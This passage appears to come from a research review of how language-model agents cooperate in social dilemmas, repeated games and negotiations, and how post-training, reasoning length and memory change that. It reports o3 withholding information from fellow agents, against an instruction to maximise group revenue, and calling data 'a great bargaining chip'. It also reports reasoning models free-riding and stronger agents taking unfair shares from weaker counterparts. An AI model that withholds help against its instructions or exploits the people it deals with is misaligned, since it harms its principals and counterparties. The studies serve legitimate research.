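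Post-training lowered cooperation in almost every setting. In a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit the other two. When that benefit was largest and players could see up to forty past rounds, the models without post-training cooperated 54 per cent of the time, those further trained on examples 16 per cent, and the fully trained ones 12 per cent. In a public goods game where each contributed unit returned 0.8 units to every player, the corresponding rates were 60, 43 and 42 per cent.

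Part of that decline may reflect a gain in capability. In the first game, the text-only models cooperated 53 to 54 per cent of the time, about what random choice would produce, even when Liu and colleagues cut the benefit of helping by more than half. Post-training made the models respond more to payoffs, and the prompt told them to pursue their own long-run payoff. But it is hard to call the result better play, since players who cooperated throughout would have earned more than players who did not. In that game, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation when the chance of another round is higher than the cost of helping divided by the total benefit to others. That ratio never exceeded 0.91, and the prompt put the chance of another round at 99 per cent.

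Post-training can greatly change how cooperative a model is without changing its size. It is still unclear whether post-training matters more than size among large commercial models. If Affonso is right that Anthropic's post-training makes the larger Claude models cooperative, then post-training can either increase or decrease cooperation.

### How people compare

Affonso reports that people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time on average in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contribute an average of 37.7 per cent of what they are given in public goods games. Both figures fall near the middle of the models' range. In the last round of repeated prisoner's dilemmas of known length, people typically cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time, more than Gemini 3 Pro and much less than Claude Opus 4.6.

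The averages are a rough standard for judging models that played repeated games, because how much people cooperate depends on whether they expect to meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses an experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues in which people played 100 rounds. As the theory of retaliation predicts, people who kept the same partner cooperated more often (56.1 per cent of the time) than those whose partner kept changing (28.5 per cent).

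Gao and Raffo gave the same payoffs to five small open models, told them to maximise their own points, and found little sign of this adjustment. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round whether or not its partner changed. Gemma's cooperation rate fell from 93 per cent with a fixed partner to 88 per cent with changing ones, while Phi's instead rose from 28 to 50 per cent. The test was small, and the prompt also told each model that it was a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. Still, a model that cooperates more than people do on average may cooperate whether or not it is safe, which would make it easy to exploit.

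A match with human averages can also mislead. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open models on games with well-documented human results. In a public goods game, eight of the eleven models compared started close to the human level, which is about half of what each player has. People contribute less in later rounds, and no model ended at the human level. No model fell within the usual human range in the repeated prisoner's dilemma either. Reversing the order of the two actions lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. Affonso shuffled the order of the options, so this kind of bias should not consistently raise or lower the rates in that study, but a rate that depends so heavily on layout is a poor guide to a model's disposition.

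Bin Tareaf also checked whether models were responding to incentives or repeating what they had read about such experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally, a rejection leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the game so that the second player got 40 points for rejecting, which made it better to reject any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models set its cut-off correctly, and it was the only one trained for reasoning.

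### When helping costs nothing

A model that defects in the prisoner's dilemma may just be pursuing its own score. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) removes this explanation with a task designed so that a model loses nothing by helping.

Ten copies of one model play the staff of a company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, and each agent starts with a different set of them. Every agent always has two tasks, each needing four specific pieces, and earns $10,000 for each task it completes. It can look up who holds a missing piece and ask for it. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy, and messages are free and unlimited. The prompt tells all ten agents to cooperate to maximise the system's overall revenue.

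The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. Pieces requested in one round are available by the next, so each agent can finish two tasks every two rounds, or about 200 tasks in total for the group. A simple program following this policy completed 204.

Eight models released by 2025 did far worse, and the more capable ones did not reliably do better. OpenAI's o3 reached 16.9 per cent of the program's total, while the smaller o3-mini reached 50.4 per cent. Across the eight models, the correlation between the group's output and the model's score on the LMArena leaderboard was 0.16 (p = 0.71). With so few models, the 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction remains possible.

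A group can fail here because its agents withhold information, or because they fail to request it or to submit their work properly. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent every necessary request, and the agents only had to reply and submit. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. A model that does badly in the first version and well in the second can do the work but doesn't help the other agents. The table gives output as a rounded percentage of the program's total, with models ranked from highest to lowest by their output when requests were automated.

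| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was helpful when asked but bad at asking. o3 seems to be the opposite, and the private notes that agents wrote each round support this. In 39.3 per cent of its notes, o3 wrote about withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. One note called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip", although the task had no market and nothing to bargain over. Notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such language.

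Yadav and colleagues' grouping of o3-mini with o3 is less convincing. Automating the requests cut o3-mini's output by two thirds, and unwillingness alone can't explain that, since the model had answered almost 95 per cent of requests when nothing was automated. Its notes hardly ever mentioned withholding. The software asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and the agents may have lost track because there were so many requests. o3's low score also reflects more than a refusal to share, since it submitted only 43 per cent of the tasks for which it had all the pieces when requests were automated, compared with 100 per cent when replies were automated.

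Yadav and colleagues then tried several simple remedies. Paying the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100 but barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro. They take this to mean that o3 could cooperate but had lacked a reason to. The details are again mixed. With the bonus, the share of requests that o3 answered rose modestly, from 60 to 69 per cent, while the share of ready tasks that it submitted rose from 45 to 77 per cent.

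Adding the three-step policy to the prompt nearly doubled GPT-5-mini's output, from 79 tasks to 157, close to the 161 that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed without it. The policy also raised o3's output, to 63 tasks. A third remedy was to hide the other agents' earnings and public messages, along with each agent's own earlier notes. This raised GPT-5-mini's output by about half, perhaps because the agents no longer saw a ranking to compete over, but Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse without the information.

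### The goal in the prompt

Withholding a document from a colleague went against the instruction that Yadav and colleagues gave, but the same kind of move could be obedient under another instruction. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a model should defect if the prompt asks it to maximise its own points, but cooperate if the prompt asks for the highest total for both players. If the prompt states no goal, as in Affonso's study, defecting shows only what the model does by default.

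If larger models are simply better at following instructions, they would defect more when told to maximise their own points and cooperate more when told to maximise the group's, without any change in disposition. The near-universal defection of newer models in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games fits this account, since they were told to maximise their own points. *Corrupted by Reasoning* likewise reports that reasoning models free-ride in public goods games. But o3's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it did not cooperate fully even when told to maximise group revenue.

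The set-up of an experiment can affect cooperation more than the choice of model. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 19.9 per cent of the time in Affonso's ten cooperation games, where most prompts announced ten rounds and gave no goal. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the same model, running without written reasoning, cooperated in 100 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds. The prompts there described a game that would probably continue and asked for a high long-run payoff. The games also differed, so the goal can't explain all of the 80-point gap. The gap is still wider than the one between any two developers' averages.

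A model told that it is selfish can cooperate more than one told that it is cooperative. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play copies of themselves for ten rounds. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, told each agent to keep its own penalty low, and said that it was either cooperative or selfish. Qwen3 235B cooperated 68 percentage points more as a "selfish" agent at most of the payoff scales. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 21 points more as a "cooperative" agent when some penalties were larger than 1, but the effect reversed when all penalties were 1 or less. In an interrogation, a "cooperative" suspect might be one who helps the police, which could explain Qwen3's behaviour but not why Haiku's depended on the size of the penalties.

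Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff by the same factor. This left the incentives unchanged, because the factor cancels out of the threshold (T − R)/(T − P). Grok 4.20's cooperation rate nevertheless ranged from 27 to 91 per cent across the ten factors they tried. They warn against treating a measured cooperation rate as a fixed trait of a model.

An agent that buys or negotiates for someone will normally have a goal in its prompt, so its default behaviour may be a poor guide to how it will treat the other side. Affonso planned tests with different stated goals but did not run them at scale. Researchers could give each goal to small and large models from one family and run them against the same opponents. This would show whether size changes the models' default behaviour or only how closely they follow the prompt.

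## Longer reasoning and longer memory

A developer can make an agent reason for longer, or consult more of its past dealings, without training a new model, by using more compute each time the agent acts. Game theorists studied players with limited reasoning and memory long before language models existed, and some of their results suggest that such players can cooperate where more capable ones would not. Experiments with language models match these results in some games but not in others.

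### Working backwards from the last round

Suppose two players know they will play exactly ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as before. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If both cooperate throughout, each scores 20. But a player who expects the other to cooperate until someone defects can score 9 × 2 + 3 = 21 by defecting in round ten, when nobody can retaliate.

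The other player can work this out too. If one player is going to defect in round ten, the other scores 9 × 2 + 1 = 19 by waiting until then to defect, but 8 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 20 by defecting from round nine. Each further step of this reasoning moves the first defection one round earlier and gains a point for the player who takes it. After ten steps, both players defect from the start and score only 10 each. This argument is called backward induction.

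Each player has to carry the argument through all ten steps and trust the other to do the same. Players who stop after a step or two defect only at the very end, as Gemini 3 Pro did in Affonso's ten-round games. Longer reasoning could therefore shorten the cooperative part of a game whose length both players know. The argument has to start from a known last round, so it gives no reason to expect longer reasoning to reduce cooperation in games without one.

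### Machines too small to count

Abraham Neyman's *Bounded Complexity Justifies Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) showed that cooperation can survive a known last round if the players' strategies are simple enough. Neyman treated each strategy as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the other player's move determines which state comes next. Grim trigger needs two states. It cooperates in the first until the other player defects, then switches to the second and defects forever.

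Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth takes more states. Against a partner who keeps cooperating, the machine receives the same input every round, so only its state can record how many rounds have passed. If it returned to an earlier state before defecting, it would repeat the same cooperative moves and never defect. It therefore needs nine states that cooperate and a tenth that defects.

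If a nine-state machine ever defects against grim trigger, it must first do so by round nine. It then scores at most 8 × 2 + 3 + 1 = 20, the same as cooperating throughout. So if both players are limited to machines with between two and nine states, neither can gain by abandoning grim trigger, and both cooperate in all ten rounds. Neyman showed more generally that full cooperation is an equilibrium of the n-round game when both limits lie between 2 and n − 1 states.

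Neyman also covered machines that can count to n, the number of rounds. For any whole number k, if the game is long enough and both players' machines are limited to between n^(1/k) and n^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player chooses a machine at random and both average at least 3 − 1/k points per round. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round in his version of the game, so a large k means almost full cooperation.

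Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (1994), in *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, found roughly how large the machines must be before cooperation fails. For any small ε, a long enough game of n rounds has an equilibrium in which both players average at least 3 − ε, if at least one of them has fewer than 2^(cn) states, where c is a positive constant that depends on ε. If both players have at least 2^(n−1) states, every equilibrium leads to defection in every round. A machine that large can carry out any strategy for n rounds, so the limit on states no longer restricts it. This size is 512 states for ten rounds and about 6 × 10²⁹ for 100 rounds.

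Machines that can easily count to n still cooperate in these equilibria because storing coded sequences of moves uses up the states that they would need for counting. The players open with these sequences and must reproduce them later.

A cooperative equilibrium can exist even if only one of the two players is limited, which is mildly encouraging for a person dealing with a much more powerful machine. But constant defection is also an equilibrium, and the proofs don't show which one the players will reach.

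Unlike these machines, even the smallest language model did not have to count rounds, because Affonso's prompts gave the round number. It only had to work out what the last round implied.

### When computation has a price

Halpern and Pass (2015), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, make a player's payoff depend on both the outcome and how much computation the player used, instead of limiting computation. One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma of known length in which using memory lowers a player's payoff and later rounds count for less, with a discount factor δ between 0.5 and 1.

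A player who follows tit-for-tat only has to remember the other's last move, while one who plans to defect in the last round, n, has to count rounds. With the payoffs used here, that defection gains 1 point, which is worth δ^(n−1) at the start of the game. At δ = 0.9, it is worth 0.39 in a ten-round game and 0.006 in a fifty-round game. If keeping count lowers a player's payoff by 0.05, planning to defect is worthwhile in the ten-round game but not in the fifty-round game. However small that reduction is, neither player gains by abandoning tit-for-tat if the game is long enough.

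As computation gets cheaper, counting rounds becomes worthwhile in longer games. In this example, it is worthwhile in games of up to 29 rounds. If the cost fell a hundredfold, that limit would rise to 73.

Halpern and Pass also considered a game where using memory reduces only one player's payoff. In one equilibrium, that player uses tit-for-tat, and the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. A person could be in the tit-for-tat player's position when facing an agent whose computation carries almost no penalty. The person would lose 2 points at the end of the relationship but keep the benefits of the earlier cooperation.

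Cooperation can fall and then rise again as the cost of reasoning decreases. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) models an evolving population of strategies in which reasoning has a cost. When the social dilemma was strong, cooperation was lowest at moderate reasoning costs. At low costs, it survived through a constantly changing mix of strategies.

### Asking a model to think first

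*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested reasoning in games played only once, so there were no later rounds to reason backward from. The title comes from a study by Rand and colleagues, who found that people who decided faster in a public goods game were more likely to contribute. Researchers still dispute what that result means.

In Li and Shirado's version, four players each have 100 points and either keep them or contribute them to a pool that is doubled and split equally among all four. A contributor gets back 50 of the 100 points, while the group gains 100. The prompt contained the rules but no goal.

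GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When Li and Shirado required it to write five or six reasoning steps first, the rate fell by about 60 per cent. Adding more steps did not raise it again, and with 15 steps the model contributed in 33 per cent of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by a similar amount. In one five-step example, the model finished by considering uncertainty and securing its self-interest, although the prompt had not told it to be selfish.

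Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of models, each with one that reasons at length and one that does not. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma, and the average percentage of its points it gave away in a dictator game, where the other player has no say. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs are 100 times those in the one above.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game | Given away in dictator game |
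|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | 96 | 50 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 16 | 20 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | 100 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3 | 2 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 99 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 96 | 93 | 32 |

The reasoning model was less generous in every pair and every game, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated nearly all the time when it reasoned, though it gave away less in the dictator game. DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, even without reasoning.

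Only some of the reasoning models were less willing to punish selfishness than their non-reasoning counterparts. When a player had taken points from a third party, o1 gave up points to punish the taker 59 times out of 100, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. R1 punished the taker every time, slightly more often than V3.

Li and Shirado then had groups of four drawn from GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game, without telling them how long it would last. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. These figures appear to count only the points that cooperation added, which could total at most 4,000.

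In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 players, GPT-4o began by contributing about 95 per cent of the time and o1 about 20 per cent. Over the rounds, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 more, until the group contributed less than half the time. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. But groups with more o1 players earned less overall, so o1's advantage depended on having partners who contributed.

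Li and Shirado suggest that training on human preferences made the models generous by default, and that reasoning techniques carry over a competitive approach from programs built to win at poker. They did not test either idea.

### Paying to enforce cooperation

A group can punish free-riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of one model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pool. The pool grew by a factor of 1.6 before the members shared it equally.

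In one of the groups, members could then use another 20 tokens to sanction each other. Spending one token on a reward gave another member one token, and spending one on a punishment took three away from them. Sanctions created a further dilemma, because everyone benefits when someone punishes free-riders, but only the punisher spends tokens. The prompts did not specify a goal.

| Model | Tokens contributed | Payoff per round | Punishments per reward | Rounds in the sanctioning group (%) |
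|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 | 0.06 | 99.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 | 0.50 | 58.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 | 0.05 | 98.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 | 0.00 | 97.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0.88 | 70.5 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 | 0.71 | 100.0 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 | 0.22 | 42.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 | 0.08 | 47.6 |
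| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 | 0.60 | 28.0 |

The five reasoning set-ups contributed less than the four other models. o1-mini's contributions eventually fell to zero, and across all rounds it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less 69 per cent of the time. The researchers based the game on a human experiment in which people contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded.

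The three o3-mini rows don't match the paper's title. They come from one model at three reasoning settings. As reasoning increased, contributions rose from 9.3 tokens to 12.6, while payoffs fell from 43.7 to 37.0.

Punishment explains the gap. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the total, and a reward only moves a token from one player to another, so without punishment the average payoff would be 40 plus 0.6 times the average contribution. That gives 48.2 for GPT-4o, which hardly punished anyone and earned 48.1. For o3-mini, it gives 45.6 on the low reasoning setting and 47.5 on the high one. Punishment lowered o3-mini's actual payoffs below these figures by about 2 tokens per player per round on the low setting and more than 10 on the high one. On the high setting, the agents averaged less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

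Results from the high setting are tentative because the researchers could afford only one run of it, as with o1-preview. The average also obscures a split between the roughly two thirds of choices that contributed at least 15 tokens and the 30 per cent that contributed 5 or fewer. More reasoning seems to have moved o3-mini away from its usual contribution of about half, sometimes upward and sometimes downward.

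Another weakness of the comparison between model types is that the researchers asked every model to justify its decision, so the models classed as non-reasoning also wrote out reasons. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, wrote that contributing everything would increase the project's earnings and its own payoff. The difference between Llama and o1-mini is therefore not simply that only o1-mini reasoned about the choice.

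### What a longer record does

In theory, memory should help cooperation, because a player can retaliate only against a defection it remembers. *The Memory Curse* tests how much memory helps language models. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds, and the researchers varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. The prompt told the agents there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and asked them to maximise their long-run payoff. The agents wrote out their reasoning before each move.

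The study covers seven open models and four games: the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public goods game, the traveler's dilemma and a trust game. In the trust game, mutual cooperation pays 10 each and mutual defection 4 each, but one of the players can get 20 by defecting while the other cooperates. Retaliation can sustain cooperation in all four games when the chance of another round is 99 per cent. The minimum chance required is highest in the trust game, at (20 − 10)/(20 − 4), or about 0.63.

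Agents that could see no history cooperated little in most games. Cooperation rose sharply once they could see the last two rounds, much as the theory predicts, but it often fell again as the record grew longer. The researchers counted such declines in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The table shows some of the larger declines and one case with no decline. Figures are the percentage of moves that were cooperative.

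| Model and game | No history | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47 | 92 | 23 | 21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, public goods | 0 | 75 | 23 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 8 | 74 | 75 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 26 | 89 | 35 | 8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0 | 51 | 33 | 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

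The other ten combinations stayed at or near full cooperation once the agents had some history. Five of them were in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation declined only for GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral-7B. Using a larger model did not always prevent this decline. When agents could see 80 past rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in the public goods game about as rarely as GPT-OSS-20B, which has a sixth as many parameters.

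The declines substantially reduced the agents' payoffs. Gemma-3-12B's average payoff in the trust game fell from 8.6 points a round with two rounds visible to 5.2 with 80. The agents' goal was to maximise their long-run payoff, so they were pursuing it poorly.

The researchers propose that a long record reduces cooperation by keeping old defections in the prompt. When an agent defects and its partner retaliates, both moves stay there for dozens of rounds as reasons to defect again. To test this, they kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested, so the length of the record alone can't explain the decline.

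They also counted words in the agents' written reasoning. Words about betrayal and risk were about as common with a long record as with a short one, but words about trust and sustaining cooperation became rarer. In combinations where cooperation survived, the agents wrote more about the future. This suggested that agents stop cooperating because they give less weight to future gains, rather than because they give more weight to the risk of betrayal.

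To test that idea, the researchers trained Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50 to almost 100 per cent in that game, from 35 to 100 in the trust game, and from 17 to 96 in the traveler's dilemma. But 98 per cent of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

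The researchers reply that the training carried over to games where the cooperative move has a different label. But the rules in their appendix use the same label in the public goods game, the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. Only the traveler's dilemma tests whether the training carries over to a different label, and some runs of that game at other history lengths collapsed into undercutting. The trained model also played copies of itself, so its scores don't show whether it would still stand up to a partner who defected.

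In an experiment closer to the position of a person facing an AI agent, the researchers paired an agent that saw two past rounds with one that saw 80. The agent with the longer record cooperated less than its partner, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game. Unlike people, an agent can keep a word-for-word record of its dealings. If the result carries over, a person might keep cooperating with an agent that is still responding to an old conflict. However, no people took part, and a person would probably notice and object sooner than a model with a two-round memory.

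### Separating reasoning from training

Most comparisons between reasoning and non-reasoning models do not separate the effects of longer reasoning from those of different training. OpenAI released o1 seven months after GPT-4o and had trained it specifically to reason. Li and Shirado assume that the models in each pair share data and training methods because their release dates are close, but close release dates are weak evidence of this. Training may have made o1 more selfish, in which case it would play selfishly however briefly it reasoned.

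Comparing one model with itself avoids this problem, but the results so far have differed. Written reasoning greatly reduced GPT-4o's contributions, extended thinking slightly reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and higher reasoning settings increased o3-mini's.

*The Memory Curse* allows the same comparison for seven more models because it repeated every game with agents that gave only their decision. The table shows how often the agents cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, in per cent.

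| Model | No history, decision only | No history, written reasoning | 2 rounds visible, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 99.9 | 2.7 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 87.0 | 47.4 | 92.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.8 | 42.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0 | 36.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100.0 | 54.4 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 100.0 | 81.7 | 96.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100.0 | 37.2 | 100.0 |

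When the agents could see no history, written reasoning lowered cooperation in every model, and by more than half in four of them. This supports Li and Shirado's result, since the same models were tested with and without written reasoning. But agents that cannot see past rounds cannot retaliate, so defecting was the best strategy for a player trying to maximise its own points. When the agents could see two rounds and so could retaliate, they cooperated nearly all the time, even with written reasoning.

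In this game, then, written reasoning made the agents more responsive to their incentives. Describing them this way is more useful than calling them selfish, because it predicts cooperation in repeated dealings as well as defection in one-off ones.

The description fits less well when agents can see a long record of past rounds. With 80 rounds visible, agents without written reasoning cooperated more than agents with it in 17 of the 28 combinations of model and game, less in four, and equally often in seven. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100 per cent of the time in the trust game without reasoning and 7 per cent with it, and reasoning cut its payoff from 10 points a round to 4.7. Gemma-3-12B, by contrast, never cooperated in the public goods game without reasoning but did so 53 per cent of the time with it. Each setting had only three runs, and results often varied widely between them, so the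 smaller differences mean little.

Results from paired models also differ across studies. The cooperation rates of Li and Shirado's two Gemini models were more than 90 percentage points apart in the prisoner's dilemma. In Affonso's data, the gap was only two points, with Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperating 28.5 per cent of the time and its thinking version 26.5 per cent. The supposed spontaneous generosity of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model without extended reasoning, also depended heavily on the set-up. It cooperated in 96 of 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study, but only 8.3 per cent of the time across Affonso's repeated games.

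Some newer models also defect without reasoning first, as Gemini 3 Flash did in *CoopEval*'s one-shot games when told to maximise its own points. If Tewolde and colleagues are right that such models learn from text written by reasoning models, testing a model with reasoning switched off doesn't show how it would behave if it had never learned to reason.

Reasoning models also differ in how they reason. In the zero-cost sharing task run by Yadav and colleagues, o3 used words such as "leverage" and "trade" 27 times per 1,000 words in its private notes, GPT-5-mini used them 14 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, used them 0.9 times. An agent already inclined to bargain may use longer reasoning to plan how to bargain, while another may use it to plan how to help. That would explain why the effect of reasoning varies so much between developers, but nobody has tested it directly.

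### Reasoning models released more recently

Li and Shirado's models are now old, and their result might have been limited to the first generation of reasoning models. The closest thing to a replication on recent models is *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It adapts an experiment first run with people, in which the participant plays 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner.

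The partner followed one of two strategies. The generous one always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection, while the extortionate one cooperated just enough to keep the other player cooperating and took the larger share. Before the game, the model was told that its partner's reputation was cooperative, competitive or unknown. After each round, it received a picture of the partner's face, which could show joy, regret or anger.

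The three reasoning models were at least as cooperative overall as most of their predecessors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated 56.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 54.4 per cent and Gemini 3 52.3 per cent. The older models ranged from 42.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 56.8 per cent for Claude 3.5. The newer models also distinguished more sharply between partners, cooperating 91.2 per cent of the time with the generous one and 17.7 per cent with the extortionate one.

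De Melo and colleagues then changed the payoffs so that cooperating was best for each player whatever the other did. The older models still defected about 40 per cent of the time, sometimes to match a partner's defection or guard against one. The newer models always cooperated. As in the prisoner's dilemma in *The Memory Curse*, the models that reasoned better attended more closely to the payoffs, which here favoured cooperation.

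This study can't isolate the effect of reasoning either, as de Melo and colleagues acknowledge, because the two generations also differ in size, data and safety training. When they reduced the newer models' thinking budgets, the models still did better than the older ones in the game where cooperating is always the better choice, so part of the improvement probably came from training. The newer models also had to explain every decision, while the older ones explained theirs only in a separate set of runs.

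The older models cooperated more with partners whose facial expressions showed cooperative emotions, but these expressions had no significant overall effect on the newer models (p = 0.47). Reputation still mattered, and the partner's moves mattered most. A person who wants one of the newer models to cooperate would do better to cooperate early than to look friendly.

The models also knew when the game would end. Against a generous partner, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in round 20, the last round, and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's expression. GPT-5.2 took only the first step of backward induction, since it cooperated with generous partners for most of the game. Someone dealing with an agent like that could protect themselves by leaving open whether the current deal will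 be the last.

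## Bargaining when one side is more capable

A player in the prisoner's dilemma has only two moves, but most dealings offer more options. A buyer and a seller can choose among many prices, add a delivery date or a guarantee, or walk away. They cooperate by finding a deal they both prefer to no deal, and they compete over its terms. A more capable agent may be better at both, so people who bargain with it could end up with a smaller share of a larger gain.

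### Enlarging the gain and dividing it

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, built a benchmark from business-school negotiation exercises and scored these two parts of bargaining separately. A party's surplus is the value of the agreement to that party minus its outside option, which is what it gets if the talks fail. If the agreement is worth u₁ and u₂ to the two parties, and their outside options are b₁ and b₂, the joint surplus is

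P = (u₁ − b₁) + (u₂ − b₂),

and the first party's share is (u₁ − b₁)/P. Negotiators create value by raising P and claim it by raising their own share.

If price is the only issue, whatever one party gains, the other loses, but when there are several issues, they can trade concessions. A job candidate who cares mostly about where she works can accept a lower salary in exchange for her preferred location from an employer who cares mostly about cost, and both can do better than if they had compromised equally on each issue.

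Suppose two weak agents, each with an outside option of zero, find a deal with a joint surplus of 80 and take 40 each. One side then switches to a stronger agent, which finds a deal worth 95, takes 60 and leaves 35. The joint surplus rises by 15, but the stronger side gains 20 and the weaker side loses 5. The stronger agent could have kept the whole increase and still left the weaker side with 40.

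The weaker side ended up worse off because its share fell from 50 per cent to about 37 per cent, and it needed about 42 per cent of the larger total to break even. In general, if the joint surplus rises from P to P′ while a party's share falls from s to s′, that party gains only if s′P′ > sP. Researchers therefore have to measure both the total and the split to find out whether a stronger agent leaves the other side better off.

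### Stronger models in three negotiation games

Zhang and colleagues measured both in their 5,000 negotiations. In one game the agents divided a set of items, in another they bargained over a treaty, and in the third they decided which shared projects to fund. The researchers varied the models, the number of tokens each could use for reasoning, the number of agents and how strongly their interests conflicted.

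More capable models reached more efficient agreements and extracted more from weaker models. The stronger agent began to take more than a fair share at a capability level within the range of current frontier models. A person who deals with a more capable agent therefore can't count on benefiting from its skill.

That conclusion depends on what counts as fair. For the first two games, Zhang and colleagues used the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of the two surpluses, (u₁ − b₁)(u₂ − b₂). If the agents in the invented example can divide their 95 in any way, the product x(95 − x) is largest when each gets 47.5. By this standard, the stronger agent took 12.5 too much, though a better outside option would entitle it to more. For the funding game, they used Lindahl cost sharing, in which each party pays in proportion to its benefit. If a footbridge costs 60 and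 is worth 80 to one village and 40 to another, the first pays 40 and the second 20.

It's less clear which kinds of negotiation favour the stronger side most. An April 2026 Princeton thesis on the project found the strongest signs of exploitation in the item and treaty games, but the later workshop paper reports that treaty bargaining was more stable under capability gaps than the other two games. In the funding game, the agents mainly struggled to coordinate at all when money was short.

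Zhang and colleagues also found that a more capable model did not always do better than a less capable one when the parties' interests conflicted strongly. This may be because there are fewer useful trades to find when both sides want the same things.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation for why longer reasoning did not reliably help in these games. Agents that were told the other side's preferences described them accurately in their written reasoning from early on, but did not reliably get better results. Longer reasoning may help an agent understand what the other side wants without helping it decide what to offer.

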